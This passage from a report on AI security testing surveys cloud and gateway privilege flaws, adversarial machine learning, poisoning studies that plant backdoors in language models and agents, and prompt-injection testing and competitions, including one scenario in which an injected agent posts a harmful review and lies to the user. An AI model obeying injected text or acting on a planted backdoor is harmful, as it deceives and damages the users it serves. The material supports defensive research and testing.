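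Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar position by considering the limits of language models. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information can reveal it. A developer who assumes this has to consider what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted, and then set permissions that keep the harm tolerable. These restrictions can make an agent less useful, for example by preventing it from installing new software or contacting new websites. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this advice, because its list of suitable sandboxes includes its own product, OpenShell. But the list also includes Docker and ordinary virtual machines, and the argument doesn't depend on which one a company picks.

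NVIDIA gives no counts for any of these flaws. Its team had assessed "dozens" of applications by the time of the earlier post and "multiple" agents for the later one. Readers can learn from the posts what to look for, but not how common each flaw was in the products tested.

### Flaws in hosting services and gateways

Many companies run their AI products on a cloud provider's machines, so they depend on settings the provider chose. In *Double Agent*, an investigation for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems. Vertex AI works through service agents, accounts that Google creates so the service can act on a customer's behalf. These accounts often have broad access to the customer's project.

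Shparaga and Hasson found two ways for a user with few permissions to take over such an account. The first involved Ray, a software library that spreads AI workloads over many machines. A user with a role meant only for viewing could get full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster, and then use the service agent's access to read and write the customer's stored data. The second involved Vertex AI's service for hosting agents. A user with permission to update an agent could make it run new code and then read chat sessions, the agent's memories and stored files. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program with high privileges uses them for someone with few.

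Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team. The pair advise customers to restrict the permissions involved, even view-only ones that look harmless.

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent on Google's Vertex AI and checked what its default account could reach. The account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, as well as restricted software images belonging to Google. Google then clarified its documentation of how the accounts work and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that the account couldn't alter the images, which matters because a tampered image could have affected other customers.

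These are either flaws in Google's product or choices that customers should know about, depending partly on how you define a flaw. Either way, a company that uses Vertex AI has to change the settings itself. A tester who looked only at the code the company wrote would miss the problem.

Another shared component is the AI gateway, a program through which a company sends all its requests to AI models so that it can manage keys, costs and permissions in one place. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. Together, they let a user with the lowest ordinary level of access become an administrator and run code on the server. The flaws arose because each layer of the software was written as if an earlier layer had already checked the user's permissions.

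An intruder in that position could read every prompt and reply, and steal the company's keys for every AI provider. The intruder could also insert a forged tool request into a model's reply on its way back, and an agent would carry it out as though the model had made it. Making the model harder to manipulate would not prevent this, because the attack changes the reply after the model has produced it.

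The repairs to LiteLLM also show why retests matter. Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. A patch five days later limited who could upload code to the server, but an attacker could still bypass the filter on that code until the developers replaced it in April. On 9 April they stopped ordinary users from widening the permissions on their own keys, but they needed two more patches because other functions contained the same mistake. The first release with all the fixes came out on 25 April.

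In October 2026 the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that one was another missing permission check and the other was server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw as in Microsoft's video case. Companies that had installed the April release already had the fixes for both. Check Point advises companies to include gateways in penetration tests and to confirm that users with limited roles cannot do more than those roles allow.

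Criminals are already attacking this layer. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes attacks that exploited LiteLLM gateways, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. The NEAR AI intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to The Block, the intruder took account details for about 100 users and gained access to 18 agents, including their chat histories.

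The intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's "confidential" mode. That mode relied on the same kind of sealed environment that Meta uses for WhatsApp, which protects data from the company that runs the machine. But SGLang ran inside that environment, so an intruder who exploited its flaw could see the same data SGLang could. NEAR AI says it now examines the software inside the environment as rigorously as the environment itself.

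### A secure stack around an unsafe model

A full-stack test may miss flaws even in the parts it covers. NCC Group described its WhatsApp review as a best effort in a fixed period and said no such review could be exhaustive. The method also cannot detect some failures, however much time the testers have.

Suppose someone gave the office assistant's model a backdoor by planting examples in the emails it was trained on. The testers check that only authorised staff can replace the model file and that the file on the server is identical to the one the training team approved. Both checks pass, because the backdoor was already in the file when the team approved it.

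An easily misled model can also pass this kind of test, because NVIDIA's recommended controls limit what a misled model can do but don't make it harder to mislead. Even with all of them in place, an email from a stranger might make the assistant give the wrong delivery date in its summary. An employee would then believe something false, but the assistant would not have opened a forbidden file, contacted an outside address or run any code.

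Reading code, which was most of NCC Group's work on WhatsApp, helps little with either problem. A reviewer can trace a missing permission check to a particular line and show the developer how to fix it. But a large model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and a reviewer who read them would not recognise a backdoor. To look for one, testers have to study how the model learned and how it responds to different inputs.

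## What does adversarial machine-learning research test, and what does it find?

Adversarial machine-learning researchers study attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data and can work even if the software has no bugs. An attacker might supply misleading training examples, find inputs on which the model fails, or use the model's answers to infer its training data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on the field, classifies attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. Control is probably the most useful of these for testers, because they can use it to identify what access an attack needs.

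| Attack family | What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a trained model | A wrong answer | A scam email gets past the model that filters spam |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | A model that has learned something harmful | Planted emails give the model a backdoor |
| Model extraction | Usually just the queries sent to the model | A working copy of the model, or details of its design | A competitor trains a copy on the assistant's replies |
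| Inference about training data | Usually just the queries sent to the model | Facts about the records used in training | An outsider learns that a certain contract was among the training emails |

The NIST taxonomy also covers prompt injection, which Microsoft treats as a separate style.

### Evasion

The altered input in an evasion attack usually fools the model but not a person. Let x be the original input, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

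maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the picture for a different one. Researchers measure size in several ways. One is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attacker make every pixel slightly lighter or darker, which few people would notice. Another is the number of pixels changed, which lets the attacker alter a small area as much as they like.

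In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The stickers changed a small area of each sign a lot, but a driver would still have recognised the signs. The stickers had to work in varied physical conditions, so the researchers couldn't tune them to a single photograph.

In a white-box test, the testers have the classifier's learned parameters, so they can compute the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. They change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, trim the change if it has grown larger than ε, and repeat. Few real attackers have this much access to a commercial product. Vassilev and colleagues say testers assume it mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible attacker.

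In a black-box test, the testers can only show the classifier pictures of signs and look at its answers. If it reports how confident it is, they can estimate the gradient from small changes in confidence. If it reports only a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit", they can search for the point where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The testers can also train a substitute classifier, run a white-box attack on that, and try the resulting pictures on the real one. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore gives it only limited protection.

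Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up. The developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly, which makes training more expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. Another is randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and uses the most common answer. For some inputs, this guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

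Many other defences failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 defences. Anyone testing a product with such a defence should ask whether its developers tried only well-known attacks or also attacks designed to defeat that defence.

### Data poisoning

Some attackers poison training data only to make a model worse. Developers usually notice, because the model's scores fall. Targeted poisoning is harder to spot because it changes the answers to only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor can affect any input that contains its trigger. In the first backdoor attack, published in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen category. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that category.

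Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day, after users taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that shares information about malicious files, causing it to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning after release, so attackers could add to the training data just by using the service.

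A language model learns mostly from text that its developer has collected in advance, much of it from the public web. A poisoner therefore has to publish something and hope that it ends up in the collection. (Planting a document in an assistant's retrieval store is a different attack, since it changes what the model reads but not what it has learned.) An attacker who can get at the model file can change the learned numbers directly, which is a risk for any company that downloads a model from someone else.

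### Extraction and inference

Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can't extract an exact copy of a model by querying it, and that guaranteeing even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. But an attacker may need only a model that performs about as well. Some researchers have instead recovered details of small models from a chip's electromagnetic signals.

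Extraction is often a step towards another attack. An attacker with a good copy of a spam filter can run white-box evasion attacks on the copy without sending the real filter anything suspicious. The owner can limit queries and watch for odd patterns, though a well-funded attacker can get around both defenses.

Inference attacks try to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already knows what is in the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had the disease.

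A simple version of the attack uses the same loss L as evasion. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model tends to have a lower loss on records it has seen. The attacker guesses that the record (x, y) was in the training data if

L(f(x), y) < τ,

where τ is a threshold, such as the average loss on the training examples. More elaborate versions train additional models with and without particular records, to learn how much difference a record makes. Other inference attacks try to reconstruct the training records, or to estimate some fact about the whole collection, such as the share of people in it with a certain characteristic.

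Differential privacy is the most rigorous defence. The developer adds carefully measured noise during training, which limits how much anyone can learn from the model about a single record. More noise gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. It doesn't prevent model extraction, because differential privacy protects only the training data.

Testers can also measure leaks directly by adding artificial records to the training data and checking whether they can detect those records in the trained model. For example, a company that trains its office assistant on past emails could include some invented emails.

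### The 250-document study

Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker must control a certain percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker would have to plant more documents, eventually too many to be practical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned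 documents through the text and trained with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is close to random. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

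With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents were a tiny part of the largest model's training data:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in total
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data, a share more than 20 times as large. Yet in Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs, the backdoor was weakest in the smallest of the four models. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

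Another experiment tested a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It continued the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, later training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, with the language-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the full fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The results were similar for a backdoor that made one of Meta's Llama models comply with harmful requests.

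This matters for a company that fine-tunes an office assistant on old emails, because a stranger could send the company a few dozen emails in an afternoon. But the experimenters wrote both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples, and someone who can only send emails would have less control over the examples.

Continued training on clean text slowly reduced the language-switching backdoor's success rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. Training on German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the backdoor, worked much better. It brought the success rate almost to zero in that model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

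Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Gibberish output is also fairly harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not by itself show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic considers it an open question whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

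### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), another group that included Anthropic researchers, tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. Their backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

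The team trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent by training it on only clean data in three stages: worked examples of instructions and command-line tasks, training to prefer safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The imagined attacker could influence only the original web text.

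The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that would naturally appear in requests at the targeted organisation. The team also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. The figures below show how often the attack worked with the more effective way after all the training, averaged over three runs.

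| Model size | Ordinary trigger, single try | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 32-try figures are the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which at least one try succeeded. Hu and colleagues emphasise them because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. At 4 billion parameters, the rare trigger worked in 1.8% of single tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have had a success within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did, because successes were concentrated on certain prompts.

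Results also varied a lot between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 24% and 84%. The increase with size still looks real for that trigger, since the worst 4-billion-parameter model, at 88%, scored higher than all three.

Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones and never issued the attacker's command. Clean models never issued it, with or without a trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

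Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. But if the trigger appears in ordinary requests, the victim supplies the input, and the attacker only has to poison the training data. Such a trigger would also be hard to filter out without blocking legitimate requests.

Clean training did little to remove this backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the worked examples, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% at the end. By contrast, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

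One possible explanation is the subject of the clean data. In that experiment, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and the preference data was about avoiding harmful answers. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data, but their backdoor concerned computer commands. The German questions that worked well for Souly and colleagues also addressed the backdoor's behaviour. If this is right, developers can't choose the right clean data for a backdoor they don't know about.

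### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Souly and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The number matters far more, at least for simple behaviours. Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't separate the two effects, because they trained models of all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same number and share of poisoned documents. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to the same amount of poison in the same amount of text.

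Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned text on the largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run for each amount. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. At 0.01% it worked on 0.8% of prompts, and at 0.0005% on 1.4%. They attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance.

The smallest of these amounts, 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens, barely worked. That is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study. The studies differ in several ways, including the later training, but 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a model.

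Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. If a model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as in that experiment, an attacker would still need about 500,000 if the number of poisoned documents is what matters, but about 50 million if their share of the training data is. To find out which matters, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for attacks that make a model output gibberish.

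It is also uncertain whether larger models are always easier to poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to make them favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a different measure. They counted commands, while Graf and colleagues compared how likely a model was to use each of two wordings.

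### Getting poison into the training data

Both backdoor studies start with the poisoned documents already in the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get them there through public comments on websites. They simulated this on saved web pages to avoid posting on real sites.

They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive. When they replaced comments on those pages with poisoned text, the text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to select training data. The overall chance for a page is the product of the three:

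0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated tools. At the same rate, the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take about 385 million attempts, which is much less plausible. Advertisements didn't work at all, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

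Other routes may be cheaper. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a 400-million-image dataset for about $60. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was already getting any chosen text into a training set, and that the exact number of documents matters less.

### Why this is research

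In the studies by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, the testers planted the backdoors themselves, in models they had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose, because they needed to know exactly what was in the data and to compare poisoned models with clean ones. A tester who receives a finished product usually has no clean version to compare it with.

The work is also slow and expensive. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 high-end graphics processors to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model, and they had to repeat this for each trigger, kind of document and random seed. So they stopped at 4 billion parameters, far below the size of the leading commercial models.

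The result also differs in kind from a full-stack finding. When Microsoft's testers found an outdated video tool, they could name the product, and its developers could update the tool. Souly and colleagues found that models trained in a certain way are vulnerable to a certain kind of poisoning. That finding applies to many companies' models, but it doesn't show that any of them contains a backdoor, and no single update will fix them all.

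### What a product team can do with the results

A product team can start by recording where its training data and models come from, including each dataset's date and who could have changed it. For each model file, the team can compare the cryptographic fingerprint with the one the supplier published, which would reveal any later tampering. The comparison can't detect poison that was there from the start. But if a backdoor is found, the team can use its records to work out which source to remove and which models to retrain.

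The team can also select its data more carefully. The company with the office assistant could exclude outside emails from the fine-tuning set, or limit how many examples come from any one sender. Filters help, but the poison may make up so little of the data that a filter has to catch almost all of it. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

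Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, so a company can run its own small poisoning experiment. Its testers could add invented emails with a harmless backdoor to a copy of the fine-tuning data and find out how many it takes for the backdoor to work. They could then check whether the company's usual later training removes it. They should keep that copy separate from the real product.

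Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since nobody can be sure the data is clean. They recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions and human confirmation for risky operations, much as NVIDIA's red team does. Software outside the model can block a harmful command regardless of what triggered the agent to issue it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

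Many security practitioners doubt that this research has much to do with real attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated tactics.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) said in a conference presentation of their work that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. The people behind those pages had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In a 2021 contest to evade another phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team, which needed 320 queries, and the third-place team both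 relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

The same slides describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, some designed to stop anyone from sending large numbers of trial messages. An attacker who could fool the final model would still have to get past the earlier layers, so a researcher who tests only that model would overestimate the danger.

Microsoft's red team similarly found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones against generative AI, and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as the second of their eight lessons, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Gradient methods take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings that optimisation programs produce.

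The practical obstacles are even greater in some fields, such as network intrusion detection, the subject of *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Outsiders usually can't query the detection systems, and the properties of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others.

This evidence is good but has limits. People report an incident only if they notice it and understand its cause, and a database is unlikely to record how an attacker designed an image. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that real attackers might not use gradients, but suggests they could try random changes and keep the best ones. That would need more attempts, but it could exploit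 the same weakness.

The criticism applies much less to poisoning, which requires neither gradients nor access to the model. Both backdoor studies used ordinary text files as the poison, and Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know what kind of model the developer would train. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring for poisoning, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone triggers it. If Hu and colleagues' trend with model size continues, the danger will grow as developers build larger models, though Graf and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this.

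Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams prioritize simple techniques and attacks on the whole system, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. That is sensible for a team with a few weeks to test a product built on another company's model, since the team can't inspect the training data. A company that trains or fine-tunes its own models should also test for poisoning, because its developers may be the only people who can still trace where the data came from.

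## What does prompt-injection testing examine, and what does it find?

Prompt-injection testers change the input to a finished application, such as a user's message, an email or an image, and check whether the application then does something its developer or user did not want. They do not change the model or its training data.

The model is vulnerable because the system prompt, the employee's request and the emails all reach it as one sequence of tokens. The application puts markers between the parts to show where each came from, and the developer has trained the model to obey some parts and only read the others. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence. Nothing outside the model stops it from following an instruction in a part it should only read, so its behaviour depends on how well it learned to treat the parts differently.

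Older software handles a similar problem better. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model can't ignore the meaning of an email in the same way when summarising it, because the summary depends on that meaning.

Many attackers disguise their text as a new system prompt or as the model's own reasoning, so that the model seems to have already approved the request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on a large public competition, found that forged system prompts worked against every model and in every scenario.

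### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection the user is the attacker, so proper permission checks limit the damage to what the attacker's own account can reach. In indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the attacker can use the victim's access even when those checks work.

"Direct" and "indirect" describe the route an instruction takes, while "jailbreak" describes the result when a model produces something its safety training should have made it refuse. One attack can therefore be both an injection and a jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that takes both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. They call this a jailbreak in the title of the case study and record the technique as prompt injection.

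Organisations also use the terms differently. Google describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an OpenAI paper, uses "jailbreaking" only for severely unsafe output. It notes that the goal of an indirect injection can be anything the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking". Comparing two test results therefore requires checking who the attacker was assumed to be and what counted as a success.

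### How a test works

Suppose the company wants to know whether a stranger could make its office assistant send out a confidential price list. The testers set up a mailbox containing an invented price list, so that nothing real can leak.

They then put hostile text somewhere a stranger could put it, such as an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation. Adding the text to the system prompt would prove little, because strangers can't write there. Each route is worth testing separately. In *LivePI* (2026), a set of realistic tests for agents, injections through group chats succeeded against every model, which suggests that part of the problem was how the agent handled chat messages.

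The attack should also suit the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read instructions in encodings such as base64, which smaller models may not understand. Encoded instructions are therefore probably not worth trying on a small model.

Next, the testers ask for a summary of the morning's email, as an ordinary employee would. They run the task many times with the hostile email in the mailbox and many times without it, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

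Testers score whether the attack worked and whether the employee got a correct summary. They check the first in the record of the assistant's actions, because the reply on the screen may look normal. An injection can spoil the employee's work even if the attack fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that measures both, the older model GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one.

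Those figures came from a language-model judge. When *INFUSE* used executable tests instead, the same tested model completed only 37.5% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. The scoring method had less effect on the measured rate of compromise. Across all models, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to the language-model judge and 15.4% according to a set of fixed rules.

Finally, the testers change a defence and run everything again. Suppose the attack first works in 12 of 100 runs and the summary is correct in 95. With a new filter, the attack works once, but the summary is correct in only 60 runs because the filter also removes genuine emails. A team that measured only how often the attack works would consider the filter a great success, and would rate a filter that deleted every email even higher.

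### What testers automate and what people do better

A thorough test soon becomes too big to run by hand. For example, testing five harmful outcomes with four places to put the text, ten wordings and 50 repeats of each combination takes 10,000 runs.

Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which it has released as open-source software. PyRIT includes collections of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form (into another encoding, for example), automated attack strategies and scorers that judge the output. It can use one language model to write variations of a prompt and another to score the replies. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT moved their operations from fully manual to supported by automation. They also acknowledge that it is a weapon, since it can jailbreak a target automatically using models without safety training.

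The testing still relies on people for several jobs. A model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable at judging replies about medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask specialists. People also decide which risks matter and work out how weaknesses in different parts of a product might combine. In one operation, the testers wrote the prompts by hand. They got an application to reveal details of its internal functions, used an indirect injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

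Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote this in January 2025, and automated attackers have improved a lot since. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) introduces PIMiner, a system that learns attack strategies. On the benchmark from a 2026 competition, its first attempt succeeded in 28.6% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human participants had averaged a 1.0% success rate per attempt against the same model. The gap is large, though the comparison somewhat favors PIMiner because the human figure includes beginners and exploratory attempts.

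OpenAI has used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes how the system sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs. The company reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest benchmark for direct injection.

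Automation can also produce many nearly identical findings. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of findings may be one attack repeated. Some automated methods reward attacks for differing from one another, but *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that these methods measure differences in the surface text. Two attacks can share no phrases and still exploit the same weakness. Testers should therefore count weaknesses as well as successful prompts.

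### The 2025 competition

The largest public test so far of both direct and indirect prompt injection against AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

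The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule to break. In one, a participant tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. AI judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model eventually broke its rules in every kind of behaviour tested.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these average success rates:

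| What the attacker wanted | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A harmful objective that overrides the agent's rules | 7.0% | no figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The paper defines these success rates by user sessions, not by the 1.8 million attempts, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million gives about 3.4%, compared with the paper's average of 12.7% for direct and indirect injection together. Gray Swan also published rates for individual models, from 1.47% to 6.49%. The paper's average is higher than all of these, so they must have been calculated differently.

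The gap between direct and indirect injection is still striking, and it appears in all three categories with figures for both. But participants chose which attacks to try and the scenarios differed, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the same instruction arrived by each route.

Later results differ on whether direct or indirect attacks succeed more often. In the customer-service tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 succeeded 64.7% of the time and indirect ones 54.7%. Indirect attacks had the higher success rate only against an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and an average of 3.77% in the indirect tests.

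One likely reason is that developers have focused on different things. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so it should do well on GPT-Red's direct attacks. In the DTap tests, Gemini's safety filter on user messages blocked attacks there but not the same content in a tool's description. Indirect injection probably isn't harder to resist in every product, but a team that tests only the chat box can easily misjudge how well its product resists injection.

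The organisers also made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most approached 100% with ten.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next big competition covered only indirect injection and added a requirement that the victim not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

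Its 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent. Eighteen involved agents that use tools for jobs such as shopping or managing a home, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified what the user had asked for, where the attacker could put text and what the attacker wanted. In one, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker hides text in an existing review to try to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted the five-star one.

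A program and a language model judged most attempts. The program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The language model then scored the agent's visible reply out of ten for concealment and sometimes for other criteria, such as whether it misled the user. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

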